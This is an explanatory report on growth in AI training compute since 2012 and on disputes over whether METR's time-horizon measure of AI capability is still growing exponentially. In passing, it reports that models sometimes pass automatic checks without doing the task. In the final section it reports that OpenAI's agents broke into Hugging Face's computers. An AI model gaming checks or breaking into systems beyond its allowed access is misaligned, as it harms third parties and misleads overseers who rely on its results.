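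OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", starts with AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to recognise objects in photographs. Two graphics processors trained it in less than a week. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that taught itself the board game Go, took about 300,000 times as much computation. That is 18 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months, which amounts to more than tenfold growth a year.

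Chips improved over this period, but most of the growth came from using more of them at once. Until 2014, most projects ran on one to eight processors. By 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100, and new training methods then raised the practical limit much further. OpenAI thought the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so it saw room for several more years of growth. Soon afterwards its co-founder Greg Brockman told a congressional committee that he expected the growth to continue for five more years.

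### What the rate implied for cost

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out the bill. With a doubling every 3.5 months, compute grows 10.8-fold a year. A dollar had been buying ten times as much computing every 4 to 12 years, which is 1.2 to 1.8 times as much each year. The cost of the largest run therefore grows by a factor of

$$\frac{10.8}{1.8} \approx 6 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{10.8}{1.2} \approx 9$$

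every year. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. On this trend a single experiment would cost $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, by about 2022. It would reach $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, a year or so later. Special chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add only three or four years.

Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise in *AI and Compute*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a computer that performs a thousand trillion operations a second, and Google charged about $450 for it. If that price held, training the largest model on the trend line would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If the price of computing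 halved every two years, the cost would pass US GDP in May 2027 instead.

They also calculated that, if the trend continued, by the end of 2025 training one model would require every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Having ten times as many chips would delay that point by only a year. Jevons had likewise found that extra coal would put off the limit to growth only briefly.

The arithmetic was right, but the trend broke long before it reached either calculated limit, as the aircraft trend had. Lohn and Musser put the likely cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator, at $4.6 million, no more than AlphaGo Zero had probably cost.

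### How much of the slowdown was real

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 systems, compared with the 15 OpenAI had used, and found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months.

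The table extends both rates from AlexNet, with all figures in petaflop/s-days. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in early 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

| Model | Date | Actual compute | Doubling every 3.4 months | Fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1,860 | 1,500 | 21 |
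| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3,640 | 810,000 | 1,300 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.8 million | 250 billion | 5.4 million |

At $450 each, 250 billion petaflop/s-days would cost about $110 trillion, close to a year of world output. (Lohn and Musser drew their trend line lower, so it gave 20,000 for GPT-3, but the model fell well short of that too.)

Steady growth of fivefold a year fits the whole period from AlexNet to Grok 4 well, but AlphaGo Zero used about ninety times as much compute as that trend implies. Growth therefore looks steep when measured up to AlphaGo Zero and stagnant when measured from it. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov used AlphaGo Zero as his starting point. He calculated that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute, and concluded that doubling now took more than two years.

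When Sevilla and colleagues limited their data to the period OpenAI had studied, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI had measured correctly. Excluding the largest models lengthened it to 4.5 months. That lowers annual growth from 9.5-fold to 6.3-fold, well over half of the way down to today's fivefold rate. The remaining difference may be noise, since the 95% range for the 3.7-month estimate ran from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes the 5.2-month doubling time equivalent to fivefold growth.

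The underlying trend may therefore not have slowed, although the record for the largest training run rose more slowly. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also describes slower growth at the start of the 2020s. Sevilla and colleagues prefer a third reading, in which a separate group of very large models appeared in late 2015 and their training compute has doubled every ten months since. But they picked out those models by eye and set the statistical threshold afterwards, and they acknowledge other interpretations are possible.

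### Spending, chips and time

Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly the pace of Moore's law. To grow faster than chips improve, developers have to spend more or train for longer. Ignoring the time that chips sit idle, the compute of a training run is

$$C = S \times p \times d$$

where $S$ is the cost of the hardware, $p$ the operations per second that each dollar of it provides, and $d$ the length of the run.

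Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, examined 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. Performance doubled every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of the hardware doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore rose by a factor of about 1.26. Training runs have also become about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Together these give

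$$2.0 \times 1.26 \times 1.4 \approx 3.5$$

Together, the three factors explain less than fivefold growth. Some of the gap probably comes from comparing different samples, and some from developers using lower-precision numbers and a larger share of their chips for one run. Spending accounts for more than half of the growth that the three factors explain.

Training runs can't keep getting longer, because waiting for better hardware eventually becomes the better choice. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have by a certain date and cannot change its hardware during the run. If the available hardware grows at a rate $g$, a run of length $d$ performs an amount of computation proportional to

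$$d\,e^{-gd}$$

which is largest when $d = 1/g$. When performance doubles every nine months, $g$ is 0.92 a year, so the best length is about 13 months. Better training methods also reward waiting, which makes the best length shorter still. Epoch AI treats one year as the practical limit and expects the longest runs to reach it around 2029, though its 90% range extends from 2026 to 2036. After that, growth loses its factor of 1.4.

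Performance per dollar could keep improving for longer, but not necessarily at the same rate. Cost per transistor is falling more slowly than it used to, and the memory shortage has made AI processors more expensive to build. Their hourly rental price rose about 30% in early 2026, enough to cancel a year of normal improvement.

### A trillion dollars a year

Spending has grown fastest at the companies that train the largest models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, as its data centres grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. The company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

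Part of this growth cannot last, because it comes from taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world triples its own, their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. Taking a larger share is a one-off gain, like the extra clock speed that chipmakers got in the 1990s by letting processors run hotter.

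Growth in total AI computing power has already slowed. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after sixfold growth in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest data-centre companies were expected to make nearly $700 billion in capital investments in 2026. Epoch AI puts total AI investment at nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that, by the third quarter, five of the biggest spenders would be investing more than their businesses brought in, so they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

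Suppose AI investment is $1 trillion in 2027 and the largest developers can no longer increase their share. To keep quadrupling computing power while chips get 30% better per dollar, investment would have to triple every year:

$$\$1\text{ trillion} \times \left(\frac{4}{1.3}\right)^3 \approx \$29\text{ trillion in 2030}$$

That is about a fifth of world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. Moore made the same kind of argument about semiconductor sales in 1995. If investment instead kept growing 70% a year, as it has recently at the largest data-centre companies, it would reach $4.9 trillion in 2030. Computing power would then grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year.

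For now, customers want more computing than the industry can supply. Total spending is rising even as computing gets cheaper, which Axios calls a case of the Jevons paradox. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses the company as a test case and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. This is consistent with the warning about 2030, because a company can be able to fund the next two rounds of growth but not the fourth.

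### Larger sites take longer to build

A company that needs a few hundred processors can rent them today, but larger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about six months, building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and building a site costing $10 billion or more, with its own power plant, takes two to three years. If computing power has to grow by a factor of $g$ every year and a project takes $L$ years, a company must order $g^L$ times as much as it has now. With fourfold annual growth, it must order twice as much for a six-month project and 64 times as much for a three-year one. Few investors would commit to a 64-fold increase before seeing results from intermediate sizes.

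Data center construction has been fast so far. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from the equivalent of 80,000 Nvidia H100 processors to 760,000 in May 2026. One recent record holder, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, cost about $35 billion and has a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

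Capacity grows more slowly in the plans that Epoch AI had collected by June 2026. Under those plans, the largest site would have 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026, 2 million in October 2027 and 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling about every ten months. The list may be incomplete, and builders often miss their dates. But sites this large take so long to build that most of those opening in 2027 should have been visible by June 2026.

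### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February. Epoch AI's researchers explained why in September 2025. Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of text (pre-training) and then improve it in other ways (post-training), such as by rewarding correct answers to math problems. OpenAI had found that extra compute helped more in post-training. But scaling up post-training requires suitable problems and many trial runs, and competitors were close behind. OpenAI therefore gave a smaller model more post-training instead of waiting until it could do the same with a larger one. The researchers expected the drop in training compute to be temporary.

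According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for a minority of the compute that companies use for research and development. The rest goes to experiments and to training models that are never released, so a company's total compute can keep growing even if its largest run does not.

The trend has also become harder to check, because companies seldom publish the figures needed to estimate their training compute. In early 2026, Grok 4, released the previous July, still held the record for training compute in Epoch AI's data. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have more than tripled by the spring. Either the record had stalled, as it did after AlphaGo Zero, or a company had broken it without saying so.

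### Forecasts to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations, 400 times as many as Grok 4 used, would probably be feasible by 2030. It considered power and chip production the tightest limits. Pilz and colleagues found that the cost and power needs of the leading machines doubled every year. The leading machine of March 2025 cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. If both trends continue, the leading machine in 2030 would cost over $200 billion and need more than 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large reactors.

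The philosopher Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027. One of his arguments concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards. When this stage made up 1% of a training run's cost, developers could increase it tenfold and make the whole run only 9% more expensive. Once it makes up half, another tenfold increase makes the run 5.5 times as expensive. Developers have already made the cheap increases, so further increases have to come from growth in total compute.

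The table shows how much the projection depends on growth after 2027. It assumes that the largest training run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4 until mid-2027, reaching $1.25 \times 10^{28}$ operations.

| After mid-2027 | Growth per year | Largest run at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The present trend continues | 5.0 | 7,000 times Grok 4 |
| Spending still doubles yearly, but runs stop getting longer | 2.5 | 640 times Grok 4 |
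| Spending is flat and only chips improve | 1.3 | 63 times Grok 4 |

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast could come true even if the fivefold trend ends, since the middle row also passes 400 times Grok 4's training compute during 2030. That row is the most plausible of the three for the next few years because it is close to the pace of known building plans, but it still requires someone to double their spending every year.

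An H100 performs about a thousand trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a site with 1.1 million of them would need almost eleven months to reach even the starting point of $1.25 \times 10^{28}$ operations. A company could link several sites or use 8-bit numbers, but it would not take much to cause the slowdown that Ord expects. That slowdown would not stop growth because, as Epoch AI points out, even constant investment keeps adding to the stock of chips for years, and the chips keep improving.

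The computing power used in the largest AI training runs began doubling every 3.4 months in 2012. OpenAI thought in 2018 that this could last for several more years, but the largest runs had already fallen behind that pace after October 2017. The trend had depended on researchers using many more chips for each new record, and for the next three years nobody spent much more on a run than DeepMind had on its 2017 record. A slower trend, in which training compute grows fivefold a year, had no confirmed break by late 2026. It depends on investment growing much faster than the economy.

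## The dispute over AI capability trends

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI model, and it is a poor measure of what the model can do. The best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit research group. In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. Less than a year later, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and concluded that growth had already passed its inflection point.

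### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each AI model then attempts every task several times. Models usually succeed at tasks that take people a minute and fail at those that take people weeks, so METR describes the chance of success $p$ on a task of human length $t$ as

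$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $\beta$ is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. (This is a logistic curve across tasks for a single model. The dispute is about whether $h$ follows a logistic curve over time.)

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which a model usually finishes much faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and its odds on any one of them can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

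METR plots the logarithm of $h$ against each model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Estimates of that doubling time have changed a good deal. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) calculated separate figures for 2024 and the first part of 2025. In January 2026, METR recalculated the horizons with more tasks (METR, 2026). It published another update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The last row of the table comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, on that update.

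| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| METR, November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The shorter periods contain only a few record-setting models, so one unusually good or bad result can change the estimate considerably. All the later estimates are still faster than the original.

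### A logistic curve fitted to raw time

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted

$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

where $d$ is the release date, $\gamma$ is the ceiling, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ set the steepness and timing of the rise. The inflection point came out as 6 June 2025. METR had rejected logistic curves because it saw no sign of growth slowing, and because small changes in early data can move the fitted ceiling enormously.

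The two groups disagreed largely because they measured error differently. METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the time horizon itself. Suppose that a curve gives twice the correct horizon for GPT-4, which was about 4 minutes, and for GPT-5, which was 137 minutes on METR's original tasks. On a logarithmic scale the two mistakes count equally. In raw time the squared errors are

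$$4^2 = 16 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 137^2 \approx 18{,}800$$

so the mistake about GPT-5 counts almost 1,200 times as much. The fit therefore depended almost entirely on models from the last year or so of the data.

Those models had improved in nearly a straight line. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024, its o3 reached 92 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5 reached 137 in August. The horizon rose by about 0.4 minutes a day in both intervals. A logistic curve is nearly straight around its inflection point, so fitting one to these numbers puts the inflection point among them. Percentage growth had slowed, with the doubling time between successive models rising from about 110 days to almost 200, but three models are weak evidence of a lasting change.

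Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty in a time horizon grows with its size. METR knows GPT-2's horizon to within seconds and the newest models' only to within hours, so fitting raw time gives the most weight to the least certain numbers. But a logarithmic fit gives a model from 2019 as much influence as one from 2025, and a line that fits seven years well can hide a slowdown in the last few months.

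### Base ability and reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for growth to slow. Companies had improved language models by using more data and larger models until this became too expensive. From September 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview, they trained models to reason through a problem in steps before answering. In the paper's second model, reasoning multiplies the ability of the underlying language model:

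$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here $b$ is base ability, $r$ is reasoning ability, which is zero for models without reasoning training, and the $\gamma$s are constants. If both $b$ and $r$ are logistic curves, one can rise as the other levels off, and their product can look exponential for years. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

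This resembles the succession of engines behind the airspeed record. The paper proves that a product of $k$ logistic curves, with inflection points spaced $\alpha$ apart, is roughly

$$f(x) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$$

between the first inflection point and the last. Its growth rate is the derivative of the exponent, $k - x/\alpha$, which falls steadily to zero as the components level off. Growth can continue beyond that only if somebody adds another component. Ge and colleagues say this plainly: new breakthroughs could sustain exponential growth, and the METR trend amounts to a prediction that they will keep coming.

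The paper is weaker as a statistical comparison. It reports a mean squared error of 27 for the simple logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but it fitted the logistic curve to raw time, whereas METR had fitted the exponential to logarithms. A two-part model with exponential components did far worse, at 2,875, even though METR's exponential is a special case of it. That could happen only because the paper fitted its two-part models to success on individual tasks and then scored them on something else. The paper acknowledges that such comparisons are unfair, that it tested every curve on the same data used to fit that curve, and that its models had more parameters than METR's.

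### The implied ceiling

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists them, o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes and xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025, had one of 110. Interpolating between their release dates gives about 103 minutes on 6 June. The implied ceiling is

$$2 \times 103 = 206 \text{ minutes}$$

or nearly three and a half hours.

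METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, so later measurements are not directly comparable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives GPT-5's horizon as 3 hours on the larger set, up from 2 hours and 17 minutes on the old one. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion gives about 4.5 hours.

On 4 February 2026, the day before the date on the preprint by Ge and colleagues, METR added GPT-5.2 to its chart with a horizon of around 6 hours. Later that month it added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was very wide, but even its lower end, 5 hours, was above the adjusted ceiling. Faisal reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week. METR had changed its tasks again by then, but the change would have to account for a ninefold difference for the ceiling to hold.

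The two-part model was closer. Its forecast matched METR's exponential trend until about July 2026, when doubling every seven months from GPT-5 gives a time horizon of about 9 hours on the January tasks. In the model, reasoning ability was near its inflection point by then and could at most double. If base ability had little left to gain, the model's ceiling was no more than about 18 hours, which also looks too low.

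Ge and colleagues did not present either curve as a firm forecast. They wrote that they wanted to "highlight the fragility of existing forecasts", and they called continued exponential growth plausible. In their conclusion, however, they went further and argued that growth "is not exponential" and is plateauing or possibly linear. The claim about a plateau has not held up, but the claim about fragility has, because reasonable people can fit very different curves to the same 15 points.

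### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

Two months later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether progress had sped up. It used four metrics: METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, Epoch AI's index of general capability, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Unlike Ge and colleagues, Epoch AI judged its curves by hindcasts. It fitted eight curves to early data, scored their predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test.

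For three metrics, fitting separate straight lines to models with and without reasoning training gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted it best. In that test a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, which is not how companies have been training their models. The WeirdML data also covered only a year before the reasoning models, too little to detect most changes.

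These results are good evidence against a slowdown between 2024 and early 2026, though Epoch AI was not looking for one. Most of its eight curves could only be straight or bend upward, and none was a logistic curve with a ceiling. All three metrics that accelerated consist mainly of programming or mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check. Companies can automatically reward a model for solving such problems, so models may improve faster on them than on other tasks.

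Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues both associate the recent gains with reasoning models, but they disagree about what follows. In Ge and colleagues' two-part model, the gains from reasoning rise quickly and then level off. In Epoch AI's best fit, reasoning put progress on a steeper line, with no limit on how long that line continues. The data up to April 2026 could not settle which is right, because the early part of a logistic curve also looks like a faster trend.

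### Alexander's burden of proof

Scott Alexander ranked the simple logistic fit first in his "hall of fame" of trends that people expected to flatten too soon, ahead of solar power and birth rates. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that anyone who says AI will never reach a dangerous level must either offer a model of progress or treat AI as a mystery. Those who offer a model should include estimates for things like data-centre construction and better algorithms, and explain where other models went wrong. Those who treat AI as a mystery, he says, should accept the Lindy rule, which gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

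This is a fair answer to people who say only that "all exponentials become sigmoids", but it is less fair to Ge and colleagues, who offered a crude model. Alexander recommends the Lindy rule only where nobody understands the process behind a trend.

But the 22% estimate depends on dating the trend from 2019. Alexander says that the expected wait before an unexplained trend changes shape equals the time since it last changed. Epoch AI found that the trend changed shape in late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. By the spring of 2026, a little over a year and a half had passed since then, which makes the chance of another change within two years about 55%. The next change could be a further acceleration.

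The rule is meant for near-total ignorance, but it also implies a surprisingly strong forecast. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months for two more years, it will grow about a hundredfold, from one working week to about two working years. Anyone who applies the 22% to METR's chart is giving that outcome a 78% chance based on the trend's age.

A trend can't support that much confidence without an explanation of what causes it. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes that METR's chart does not show how companies made the gains. He attributes many of the recent gains more to the software around the models, such as tools that run and check code, than to larger models. If he is right, the trend could outlast a slowdown in training compute or stop once the useful tools are in place, and the chart so far would look the same in either case.

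Without a causal account, a plateau is as hard to predict as continued growth. American utilities in 1973 had a longer and smoother trend than METR's, and they should have asked whether power plants were still getting cheaper to run. The corresponding questions for the time horizon are whether training compute can keep growing and whether rewarding models for checkable answers will keep improving their performance on longer tasks.

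### Too few long tasks

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if the model solves some of the tasks and fails others. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR has to guess the model's horizon by extending the fitted curve beyond them. Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR needs skilled people to spend days completing each one.

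Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this stage by February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months might have been a statistical artefact. In May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A real plateau or a further acceleration would have been hard to see for the next six months.

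The human times on the other axis are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to account for people who failed a task and for tasks that nobody completed. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, never changed by more than 10%.

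The doubling time is more robust because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor $c$ leaves the slope alone:

$$\ln(c\,h) = \ln c + \ln h$$

The line moves up or down, but its slope stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the recent pace it would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months. The slope could still be biased if METR hired better people for the harder tasks, because the times for long tasks would then be too short relative to those for easy ones. ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

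A doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, models covered most of the easier range. They have since improved faster in the harder range, which makes the acceleration more impressive than it looks on METR's chart.

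### Checkable tasks and real work

Critics also question whether the tasks are worth measuring. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are contrived, and that METR timed too few people, many of them from its staff's contacts. METR had already listed several ways its tasks differ from real work. A computer scores them, they rarely involve other people or scarce resources, and few penalize mistakes. Models did substantially worse when METR scored their work as a whole instead of only running the automatic checks. The automatic scores also depend on judgment, because models sometimes pass a check without doing the task, and METR's reviewers have to decide which of those runs to count.

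Another dispute is over the 50% success rate, which Marcus calls a low bar because an employer would want more reliable work. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes on the original tasks, but its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. METR replies that the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the trend does not depend on which success rate is used.

On real work, however, the choice seems to matter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares benchmark projections with data from inside AI companies. Naam estimates that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while the projected task lengths were 41 and 33 times as long. He adds that OpenAI's task length at this success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections implied.

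OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports more encouraging results. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. We can put these numbers into METR's formula, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
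| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

This calculation is rough because it fits two numbers to two data points each time, and the 80% horizons are well below the task lengths that the data cover. But it shows how both accounts can be right. Agents at OpenAI got much better at long tasks, with a 50% horizon that doubled about every five months, and METR's headline measure mostly reflects that improvement. Their success on short tasks hardly improved, which is mostly what Naam's chosen measure picks up.

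METR's November update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of the results. The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody has yet measured such abilities for long enough to know their trend. They may be improving just as quickly from a lower starting point, or hardly at all.

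### Faster progress at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published a report on Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main result, which is that Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had previously, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

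METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that about 80% of it came from researchers using AI in their work, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. If the estimate is roughly right, better AI now speeds up AI research, a feedback like the one between population and technology in hyperbolic growth. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

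Outsiders can't check most of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals during this period, so its acceleration overstates that of the leading models as a group. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that more spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the faster pace. Their finding need not contradict METR's, because a company can spend more on experiments and staff without changing how it trains its largest model.

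The result also depends on unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. He thinks that interpretation no longer holds once the unreleased models are included. As with global warming, the case for a break rests on the last few data points, which are the most likely to mislead.

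### Ending a trend by decision

AI companies could also end the trend deliberately. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 after its agents broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. It announced a broader pause in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump did not.

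If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a two-week halt would leave it less than 10% below trend, far too little for METR to detect. A year's halt would leave it at a tenth of the trend value. Even after a year, growth might resume at the old rate or the time horizon might quickly return to trend, because builders would probably have kept adding data centres and chips during the halt. This report counts a trend as broken only if the growth rate itself stays lower.

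A pause by one company would not stop METR's trend, which follows the best models from any developer, because a rival would take the record a few months later. A pause would have to cover every company near the front, and each would have to trust the others to observe it. Companies might also keep training models but stop releasing them. METR's public chart would then go flat while progress continued, and only people with access to the unreleased models would know.

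Government decisions helped end the airspeed trend, and no engineer could have predicted them from the speed curve. Mowshowitz similarly writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that forecasts of very rapid progress in 2027 would have to move later if companies or governments limited the pace. Alarm over those forecasts makes such limits more likely, so extrapolating the trend could help stop it.

METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and faster since 2024. In a February 2026 paper, Ge and colleagues dated its inflection point to June 2025, but leading models passed the implied ceiling within weeks. By late November 2026, nobody had shown a slowdown on tasks with checkable answers. The trend depends on growing compute, further gains from training models to reason, and, increasingly, AI's own contribution to research.
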